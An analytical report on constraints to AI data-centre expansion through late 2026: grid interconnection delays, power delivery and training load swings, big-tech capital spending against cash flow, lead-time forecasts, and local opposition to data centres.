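The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026. The computing equipment there can draw about 1,037 MW, and cooling adds roughly a fifth. xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, is next, at 946 MW. Epoch expects most of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking could be wrong, but the growth since 2024 is much too large for such errors to explain.

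Planned growth over the next two years looks slower. The largest site on Epoch's list is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in May 2028. Compared with New Carlisle's capacity in late 2026, that would mean the record doubles about every 17 months. At the earlier pace, it would reach about 3,800 MW by May 2028. Epoch's list leaves out planned sites where construction hasn't started, so a larger one could still appear, especially if someone builds as fast as xAI did.

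The shortage of chips could also explain why the largest sites are growing more slowly, as could companies spreading their capacity over more sites. Projects that miss their dates for lack of power would be better evidence of an electricity shortage. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune she expects 50% to 60% of data centre projects to take longer than the one to two years that developers are counting on. Such delays would not necessarily lead developers to abandon the projects.

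## Delivering power to the site and to the chip

A data centre can use a power plant's output only if the grid can carry it to the site. Suppose a region's power plants can produce 2 GW more than customers need, but the only line to a planned data centre can safely carry 1 GW and already carries 900 MW on the hottest afternoons. At those times the data centre can get at most 100 MW.

### From the request to the transformer

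Electricity travels along high-voltage transmission lines to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and then through the building to the racks and chips. To connect a site, a developer has to ask the utility or grid operator. Engineers then study whether the new load would overload any line or transformer. If it would, the developer has to wait for a grid upgrade.

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a survey, estimates that a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid's part of the work takes 5 to 10 years. The grid study alone can take about two years. The grid operator PJM has proposed a 12-month process that it says would be twice as fast as its current one (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026).

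| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Connection request and grid study | About two years in PJM |
| New lines and other grid upgrades | 5 to 10 years |
| Large transformers and cables for lines and substations | Average lead times roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024 |
| Building | 18 to 36 months |
| Installing racks and chips | Weeks to about three months |

Some stages overlap, so the total time is less than the sum of the stages' times. A developer can build the data centre while waiting for a grid connection, and Song and colleagues mention finished ones that had no connection.

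The total wait varies greatly by region:

| Region | Operating capacity | Planned capacity | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.9 GW | 0.3 GW | 10 years |
| Tokyo | 1.2 GW | 1.7 GW | 10 years |
| London | 1.3 GW | 1.3 GW | 7 years |
| Virginia | 11.3 GW | 37.5 GW | 7 years |
| Atlanta | 1.8 GW | 10 GW | 5 years |
| Dallas | 1.8 GW | 10 GW | 2.5 years |
| Mumbai | 0.8 GW | 1.0 GW | 2 years |

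A seven-year wait for power slows growth because too few developers applied before the rush for AI chips began in late 2022. A project that joined a seven-year queue in 2023 gets its power in 2030. Developers have responded by building where the wait is shorter or by generating power on site. Grid operators in Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands have stopped accepting new applications.

Part of the delay comes from how grid operators calculate spare capacity. According to Song and colleagues, they usually assume that a new user will draw its maximum power at the grid's yearly peak. They may therefore refuse a data centre whose owner is willing to cut its demand for those few hours. Duke University's estimate that the US grid could take 76 GW of flexible new demand depends on operators changing this practice.

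### Speculative requests in Texas

Many operators used to handle applications in the order they arrived, which rewards developers for applying before they have land, money or customers. A company that wants one 500 MW site but applies in four places adds 2 GW to the queues. Engineers then have to study demand that will never appear, which delays serious projects.

The most extreme example is in Texas, where ERCOT, which runs the main grid, faces requests to connect an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is about 16 times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. The highest demand ever recorded on the grid is a little over 90 GW. In August the queue held more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres (both from the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*). Thomas Gleeson, who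 chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

Far fewer projects have made it through the process. ERCOT's slides for a February 2026 conference of NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, list 5.7 GW of large users in operation. Another 3.1 GW had permission to switch on but weren't yet operating, and 14.1 GW had approved planning studies. Together these amount to less than 5% of the August queue.

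On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that want to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT paused Batch Zero, its first study of large users as a group, and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more permission to switch on. Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reports that developers must disclose their expected power and water use, their owners, and whether they plan to generate their own electricity. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

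The agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, which led to reports that the freeze was over. But as of 28 November, The National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT has until 10 December to file its audit reports, and the utility commission plans to discuss them on 17 December.

ERCOT's provisional sorting of projects in September gives an idea of what the audit may find:

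| Group | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66 GW |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 128 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302 GW |

These groups total slightly more than 474 GW but far fewer than 1,800 projects, so the two counts don't match. A project left out of the first study isn't necessarily speculative. Still, ERCOT excluded about 60% of the capacity it sorted, and even the top tier would add demand equal to almost three-quarters of the state's record. The size of a queue is therefore poor evidence of how much power AI will need, but Texas would face a large increase in demand even if most of the requests disappeared.

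Regulators are trying to discourage speculative requests. In November, the Texas commission's staff proposed a standard contract under which large users would pay the full cost of their connection facilities and a minimum bill based on their contracted peak demand. Texas, Britain and several other places have switched to a first-ready, first-served rule, which favours projects that are likely to go ahead.

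### Federal rules for connecting large users

ERCOT is largely outside federal jurisdiction. In most of the rest of the country, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission, while states decide on retail service and where companies can build.

On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose new ones, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). It wanted clearer application and study procedures, rules to protect other customers from the cost of upgrades, rules for data centres next to power plants, and connections for users who can reduce their demand. FERC did not set a uniform national rule, and Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration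 wanted. But Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that David LaCerte of FERC said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

By 1 December all six operators had filed proposals, which differ widely:

- **PJM** would study large users and new power plants together in a single 12-month cycle. Some users could connect sooner if they can cut demand within five minutes of an order. Their first failure to comply would bring a 120-day suspension, and the second would end the service.
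- **The Southwest Power Pool**, which covers much of the Great Plains, would limit how much of an upgrade other customers pay for to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. For any user above 50 MW the limit is therefore $25 million, and the user pays the rest.
- **New England's operator** would require large users to bring new power supply if they want firm service, meaning service the operator can't routinely interrupt.

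The Southwest Power Pool also proposes a connection for flexible users, who would lose grid power whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. Electricity in neighbouring Texas sells for $30 to $40. If prices in the two regions are similar, a data centre with this connection would have no grid power much of the time.

None of this will shorten the wait soon. PJM expects to accept the first applications under its new process in late November 2027, so a 12-month study would end in late 2028, and any construction on the grid would start after that.

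PJM has already lost one dispute over its authority. In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier plan to cut off large users that lacked matching new generation (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM may keep a register of large users, but states decide which customers lose power first in an emergency, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. This matters to developers because the amount of power utilities can deliver to flexible users depends partly on who has the right to interrupt those users' supply.

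### From the building to the chip

Inside the data centre, the difficulty is delivering a lot of power to a small space. An Nvidia rack with 72 B200s needs 86 kilowatts for those chips alone. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia report that GPUs account for more than half of the power that designers set aside for such a server, so the whole rack needs between 86 and about 170 kilowatts.

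Power equals voltage times current, so a rack that draws 120 kilowatts at 50 volts, a typical voltage inside today's racks, needs conductors that carry 2,400 amps. At 800 volts, they would carry 150 amps. The heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the same conductors would lose about 1/256 as much. Designers can instead use much less copper and leave more room for chips. Nvidia announced an 800-volt design in 2025.

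The new designs distribute direct current, which flows in one direction. The grid supplies alternating current, but chips run on direct current, and every conversion loses some energy. If each conversion is 98% efficient, about 90% of the power arrives after five conversions, compared with 94% after three. But direct current is harder to interrupt safely, so data centres need different circuit breakers and other equipment that manufacturers don't yet make in large numbers.

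Nearly all the electricity a rack uses turns into heat. Fans would have to move almost seven cubic metres of air a second through a single rack to remove 120 kilowatts of heat, if the air warmed by 15°C. About two litres of water a second would remove the same heat, which is why dense racks use liquid cooling.

GPUs take only about 40% of an AI data centre's power because cooling and other equipment use the rest. At Amazon's New Carlisle site, cooling adds roughly a fifth to the power used by the computing equipment, so that equipment uses about 83% of the total. If GPUs take half of that, their share of the total is about 42%. The other half goes to ordinary processors, memory, network equipment, fans and losses in power conversion.

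Better engineering can raise this share, but only once. Cutting cooling power from a fifth to a tenth of the computing load would let a site run 9% more computing equipment on the same connection.

Operators can also fit more chips into a power budget by running each one below its maximum power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster whose designers first limited each B200 GPU to 960 watts, below its rated 1,200, which lets the same GPU power budget support 25% more chips. The operators later found they could raise the limit, but this improved performance by only 2% to 3%, so a moderate limit seems to have little effect on performance.

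### Why demand swings during training

Choukse and colleagues report that during training, a GPU draws close to its rated power while it calculates and can fall close to idle power while the chips exchange gradients. All the chips do this at the same time, so their swings add up instead of averaging out. In a data centre that draws 1 GW, GPUs use about 400 MW. If their power drops by 80% in each exchange, the site's demand falls by 320 MW and then jumps back, often within a second or two.

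Power plants can't follow such changes. NVIDIA writes that generators need 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Until they do, the imbalance disturbs the grid's voltage and frequency.

Regular swings are more dangerous than single ones because of resonance. A child on a swing goes higher if someone pushes at the right rhythm, and parts of the grid also have natural rhythms:

- **Below about 1 cycle a second:** regions joined by long transmission lines can pass power back and forth.
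- **From 1 to 2.5 cycles a second:** generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants can oscillate against each other.
- **From 7 to more than 100 cycles a second:** the shaft that connects a turbine to its generator can twist back and forth until the metal tires or breaks.

In the training run that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, which overlaps with the first two ranges. They also warn that the swings could damage turbine shafts, but by their figures, only the faster, weaker components of the swings could do this.

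The best precedent for oscillations across the grid came in January 2019, when a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations with a driving force of about 200 MW. They stopped only when operators took the plant out of service. They caused no serious disruption, but a large training run could produce bigger swings. By May 2025 grid operators in Texas and Virginia had each recorded an oscillation caused by computing equipment, according to a list from CIGRE USNC (2025). E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports that a NERC white paper rates the fluctuations during AI training as high in both likelihood and impact.

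### How operators can smooth the load

Operators can keep the chips busy during the exchange. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that makes GPUs do unneeded matrix multiplications whenever their activity falls. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it wasted energy and occupied many CPU cores. The 100 MW cluster also runs smoothing software all the time, and this completely removed the pulses from training.

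Nvidia's GB200 can do something similar in hardware by keeping each GPU's power above a minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of the rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%. GPUs can still briefly exceed their rated power by 10%, so the swings would be too large for some utilities, for example one that allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

Batteries and capacitors waste much less energy. They charge while the chips wait and discharge while the chips calculate. In the 1 GW example, if each phase lasts one second, the storage has to supply or absorb 160 MW for that second, which is only 44 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric-car batteries hold. But the cycle repeats more than four million times in a 100-day run, which suits capacitors better than batteries.

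Starting or stopping a run requires much more storage than the regular swings do, because some grid operators limit how fast a user's demand may change. Song and colleagues give limits of 60 MW a minute in Denmark and 10 MW a minute in Alberta. If the GPUs suddenly stop and demand has to fall by 320 MW, the storage must absorb about 14 MWh at the Danish rate and about 85 MWh at Alberta's. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage in the racks for the regular swings, and software or the GPUs' own controls for starting and stopping.

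One paper calls power stabilisation a "critical bottleneck" for larger training runs, but its results point to a smaller problem. Keeping GPUs busy to smooth the load raises a site's average demand, not its peak, so the site doesn't need a bigger connection. Storage can even lower the peak. Smoothing makes training more expensive, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips a site can power.

### When data centres disconnect together

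A harder problem arises when many data centres disconnect from the grid at once. A short circuit on a transmission line briefly lowers the voltage nearby, and data centres often respond by switching to backup power to protect their equipment. The grid then suddenly has too much generation.

On 22 July 2026, a fault on a single line in northern Virginia was followed by the largest transfer of demand to backup power that PJM has experienced, about 3,800 MW, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). Utility Dive reports that PJM's total load fell by 3.8%. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the disturbance reached from Washington to Chicago. PJM says the grid suffered no significant loss of reliability, although voltage and frequency swung widely. Two earlier events in the area, in July 2024 and February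 2025, involved about 1,500 MW each.

The remedy is ride-through, the ability to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. Texas has adopted ride-through requirements for large computing sites, and Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a draft NERC white paper recommends them as a model for all of NERC's territory. PJM proposed its own requirements in November.

NERC has no binding rule yet. Its May alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for utilities and grid operators but carries no penalties for ignoring them. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) set December as the target for adopting a binding standard, which would apply to the data centres themselves. The draft criteria cover sites of 20 MW or more.

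One of the seven actions is to work out how much more computing load an area can take before its voltage or frequency becomes unstable. Where data centres can't stay connected during grid faults, this stability limit could restrict new connections even if the lines and transformers have spare capacity.

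## Money and construction times

Grid upgrades, gas turbines and chip factories all depend on buyers who can pay for more of them each year. Most of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle. Advisor Perspectives (2026) forecasts that spending on data-centre infrastructure will exceed $750 billion in 2026 and that these five companies will pay for the vast majority of it.

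### What the largest buyers spend

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had over $210 billion of capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined plans for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. In October the range was $720 billion to $740 billion. The top of the range fell because Microsoft, which had the money to spend, cut its plan by $5 billion when other companies delivered data-centre capacity late.

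The 2026 capex total is nearly three times the 2024 level (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*), so spending has grown about 1.7x a year. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, new capacity should grow about 2.4x a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 2.5x. The match is partly luck, since capex also pays for things like Amazon's warehouses. Still, growth depends heavily on money, because with flat spending new capacity would grow only 1.4x a year.

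### When spending overtook cash flow

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before investment. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' accounts since early 2023 and found that their capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continued, capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

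It did. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026) cites an estimate that the five companies spent $32 billion more than their operations brought in that quarter. The estimate comes from the research arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, but figures for the individual companies add up to almost the same amount:

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion |
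| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Oracle (June to August) | $23.0 billion | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | $18.6 billion |

According to Advisor Perspectives, capex overtook operating cash flow in the second quarter, which is within Epoch's margin of error. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports capex of $556.9 billion and operating cash flow of $542.9 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Capex had not exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011.

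Alphabet's and Meta's capex overtook their cash flow much sooner than Epoch's trends suggested. Those trends put the crossover in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of that year for Meta. Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) attributes part of Alphabet's shortfall to one-off costs, including a $5.2 billion European fine. Without the fine, Alphabet would still have been almost $4 billion short.

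These companies can be profitable even when their free cash flow is negative, because they pay for a server at once but count its cost against profits over several years. In the same quarter, Amazon (2026) reported the highest operating margin in its history.

### How they pay for the rest

The five companies first cut back on buying their own shares. Murugaboopathy reports that they spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down 83% from a year earlier. They can free up little more money this way, because most of what they still pay shareholders is dividends, which companies are reluctant to cut.

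They have also borrowed and sold new shares. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, while Alphabet raised $29 billion from debt and about $12.4 billion from share sales. CryptoPotato estimates that AI-related bonds issued in US dollars totaled roughly $419 billion by mid-October, about 90% more than in all of 2025.

Investors are becoming less patient. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day after its October results, according to Love and Soper (2026), in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*. They also report slower growth in Google's search advertising and Amazon's online shops, which help fund the companies' AI spending. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* adds that Google doesn't yet earn as much from advertising around AI answers as from ordinary search links, so AI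 could weaken a business that funds it.

The shortfall is manageable now but would grow quickly if capex kept outpacing cash flow. Bank of America expects capex to reach up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than cash flow, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If capex then kept growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, the shortfall would be about $750 billion in 2028 and $1.8 trillion in 2029, and lenders and shareholders would have to supply several times as much as they do now. If capex slowed to the growth rate of cash flow, new computing capacity would grow about 1.7x a year (1.23 × 1.4) instead of 2.5x.

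### What customers have promised to pay

Much of this spending depends on AI developers that rent computing power and have no older, profitable business to pay for it. Press reports about the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 often rely on unnamed sources. The financial accounts of the two companies' suppliers are firmer evidence of what customers have promised to pay.

Oracle is the most exposed company. Oracle (2026) reports a $664 billion backlog of signed contracts. Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026) lists OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, AMD and SpaceX's AI business among the customers. Oracle expects around half of the backlog to become revenue within 36 months, or about $110 billion a year on average. Its cloud infrastructure business earns about $30 billion a year. Some of the backlog is for ordinary software, but customers would still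 have to pay Oracle far more than they do today.

If a large customer can't pay, Oracle still owes its own creditors. Primary Ignition reports that Oracle has $125 billion in debt and, as of February, had another $261 billion in lease commitments not yet on its balance sheet. Those leases run for 15 to 19 years, while Alphabet expects its servers to last about six. S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating in July.

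Oracle has responded by asking customers to provide more of the money. Customers' advance payments covered $11.4 billion of its $28.5 billion of capex between June and August, and most new contracts require customers to pay early or bring their own chips, according to CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*. This protects Oracle, but customers have to raise the money before they can use the chips.

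Cloud revenue is also an imperfect measure of demand from outside the AI industry. Amazon's new cloud customers in the third quarter included Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle, which are all part of the AI build-out. Meta told investors that its own AI, Muse, is very expensive to run and will become profitable only once it is more than ten times as efficient and its revenue has grown.

### The argument from lead times

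Even with unlimited credit, companies have to wait for what they order. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that these waits would get longer as AI projects grew, and that this would slow the growth of compute:

1. Nobody knows how much a much larger AI system would earn, and a wrong guess would be extremely expensive. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a system a thousand times larger could cost $10 trillion.
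2. Investors therefore expand in steps, perhaps tenfold each time, and look at the returns before paying for the next step.
3. Each tenfold step adds about a year to the lead time, here meaning the time from planning a new AI model to releasing it.
4. Investors therefore wait longer for evidence at each step, and growth slows.

Epoch supports the claim about longer waits with estimates of what limits projects of different sizes:

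| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
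| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch uses OpenAI as an example. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2x a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

The delay is so long because every late step also postpones all the later ones. Suppose OpenAI grows in steps of 2.2x, and the first step takes a year. Each step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each takes about four months longer than the one before:

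| Value of compute | At a constant pace | With longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| $160 billion | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| $350 billion | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| $770 billion | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | Late 2030 | Late 2034 |

This simplified calculation comes close to Epoch's date, but the result is sensitive to how fast lead times grow. Epoch also considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months to the lead time, in which case the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2032.

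The argument applies to a developer's total compute. Epoch thought developers could still grow their training runs 5x a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for each run.

### Ways around the delay

Companies can build large sites in phases. They can train and run models in the first building while they finish the others, so investors see some returns before they have paid for the whole site. For this reason, Epoch used the low end of its estimates for very large data centres.

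Companies can also build faster, as xAI did in Memphis, or apply for permits before they have raised the money. Suppliers can start early too. The longest lead time Epoch gives is four or five years, for a new chip factory, but TSMC is already building or planning nearly 20 factories, so a developer that needs their chips in 2029 won't have to wait that long.

Revenue can arrive before a project is finished. Oracle's customers sign contracts and pay deposits before they receive the chips, so Oracle doesn't have to guess whether anyone will rent them. This reduces Oracle's risk more than the industry's, because the AI developer that signs the contract still doesn't know what its next model will earn.

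A government could pay for expansion without waiting for returns. Epoch mentions an "AI Manhattan Project", named after the American programme to build the atomic bomb, as one way to shorten lead times. Public money would remove the need to expand in cautious steps, but factories and power plants would still take time to build. In 2026 the largest buyers were still relying on their own cash, debt and share sales.

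### What has happened since

Investors have been much less cautious than Epoch expected. The five companies' capex doubled in the first nine months of 2026, and Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. These companies are ordering more capacity before they know how much their previous investments will earn.

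The evidence on construction times is more favourable to Epoch. Microsoft spent less than planned because capacity arrived late. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which will need more than 1.5 GW, is due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project started.

Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and their partners, may be somewhat behind schedule at its first large site, in Abilene, Texas. The developer, Crusoe, aimed to reach 1.2 GW there in 2026, two years after construction began. In Epoch's November ranking of the largest AI sites, Abilene was behind Colossus 2, whose computing equipment can draw 946 MW. A finished 1.2 GW site would probably have ranked higher, but Epoch's estimates aren't precise enough to be sure that Abilene is late.

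CNA mentions reports of delays at Stargate caused by labour shortages, permits and lack of power. Delays at individual sites have not stopped Oracle from growing quickly, however. The company says it delivered 850 MW of data-centre capacity across all its sites and customers between June and August, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. At that rate, it would deliver 3.4 GW in a year, about a fifth of the power needed by the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025.

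It is too early to say whether Epoch's forecast is right. In the simplified calculation, longer lead times delay OpenAI by only about four months by late 2027, which is hard to detect. The effect would be obvious only around 2029.

### Whether spending can keep growing after 2029

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that money will run short before construction times matter much. The largest training system in 2022, used for GPT-4, had about 24,000 chips. Nesov expected the largest in 2026, at Abilene, to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips. That would be a 160-fold increase in FLOP/s in four years, or 3.55x a year.

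Only about 1.4x of that annual growth comes from cheaper computing, and the rest comes from larger budgets. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov put Abilene's cost at $22 billion to $28 billion. At that rate, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure "borderline plausible" but thinks nobody will pay the 2030 figure unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

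If budgets stop growing, the speed of the largest system grows only 1.4x a year. Nesov expects a 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028, and calculates that repeating it at that rate would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

Commenters on the essay raised two objections. One was that chip sellers would have to cut their profit margins if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that removing the margin could lower the cost of a system by at most 60%, which would save less than three of the 22 years. The other came from a commenter who modelled supply instead of budgets and expected long-run growth of about 1.56x a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17.

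Nesov also assumes that budgets stop growing. If spending instead grew 23% a year, in line with cash flow, compute would grow about 1.7x a year, and the same 2,000-fold increase would take about 14 years.

Revenue has grown quickly since he wrote the essay in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, sales rose 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud, although Google's figure includes sales of its own AI chips. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121%. The four businesses' combined revenue was about $117 billion in the quarter, roughly 59% more than a year earlier. It is growing much faster than the companies' total cash flow, but still more slowly than their capex.

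The $140 billion system now looks affordable, since Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. The $770 billion system would still be hard to afford. If the five companies' operating cash flow keeps growing 23% to 29% a year, it will reach about $1.7 trillion to $2 trillion in 2030, and the system would take roughly 40% to 45% of it. Several companies would have to pool their money, or AI revenue would have to grow considerably faster than total cash flow does now.

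Some financial forecasts also point to a slowdown before 2030. Yicai reports that S&P expects the five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. A recovery requires capex to grow more slowly than cash flow for a while. Oracle told investors in October that its capex would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in the year starting June 2028 (Sawalka 2026, *How Will Oracle's Heavy AI Spending Shape the Stock's Cash Flow Trend?*). But Oracle has unusually high debt, and part of the decline may only reflect customers buying the chips themselves. Amazon, by contrast, expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and plans to spend "meaningfully more" next year.

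## Local opposition and electricity bills

A company that can pay for a data centre still needs suitable land and local permits, and American communities have become much less willing to grant those permits. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some trackers count a few more measures, but they also show that the industry lost almost everywhere.

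### What the ballot measures do

About half of the measures were in Ohio. The rest were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. They restrict data centres in different ways:

- **Limits on power demand** were the most common kind, typically at 25 megawatts. That is enough for an ordinary data centre or about 8,000 B200s, but far too little for a large AI site.
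- **Bans** passed in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard with more than 75% of the vote. One Kansas measure bans data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it.
- **Moratoria** stop new projects for a limited period, for example 180 days.
- **Consent rules** require officials to get voters' approval before a large project can go ahead.

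The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a rule requiring public hearings before large industrial projects could be approved, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes all the other measures as banning construction or halting planned facilities, which overstates their effect. Many apply only to facilities above a certain size or for a limited time. State law also often protects projects that already have their final approvals, under what are called vested rights. A developer still waiting for a zoning decision has much less protection.

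The results also don't show how the whole country would vote. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they came from places where opponents had already organised.

### Opinion surveys

National surveys show that opposition is widespread elsewhere too. In June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adult citizens about building new data centres in their area. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that 61% somewhat or strongly opposed it, up from 49% in February and March, and only 14% supported it. Opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed.

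Views of AI itself barely changed over those months. Frequent users of AI were more optimistic about it but opposed local data centres about as much as everyone else. Opposition may therefore persist even as more people use AI.

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) gives some of the reasons for the opposition. Between January and August, the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and the share who thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%.

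### How a data centre can raise other people's bills

A data centre pays for the electricity it uses, but it can also make electricity more expensive for its neighbours in three ways:

- **Wholesale prices:** the most expensive power plant needed at any moment usually sets the price for all of them. Suppose a region uses 10,000 megawatt-hours in an hour at $40 each. If a new data centre forces the grid to switch on a plant that charges $44, the other customers pay $40,000 more for that hour without using any more electricity.
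- **Reserve capacity:** some grid operators pay plant owners to be available when demand peaks. A higher expected peak raises these payments, which all customers share. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, call data centres the dominant cause of the record rise in PJM's capacity prices for 2025/26. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) lists them as only one of several causes.
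- **Shared grid costs:** regulators often divide the cost of new lines according to past consumption. A data centre that hasn't opened yet has none, so existing customers pay for much of the work done on its behalf.

Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated some of these effects in a study published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. They analysed electricity demand and infrastructure projects on four large US grids from 2020 to 2025, along with data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest* (2026). They estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* reports no clear increase in New York and New England,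 where companies have built few data centres.

Household bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices. Arshad notes that wholesale prices account for only 30% to 50% of a bill, so a 20% increase in wholesale prices would add 6% to 10% to the bill if suppliers passed all of it on.

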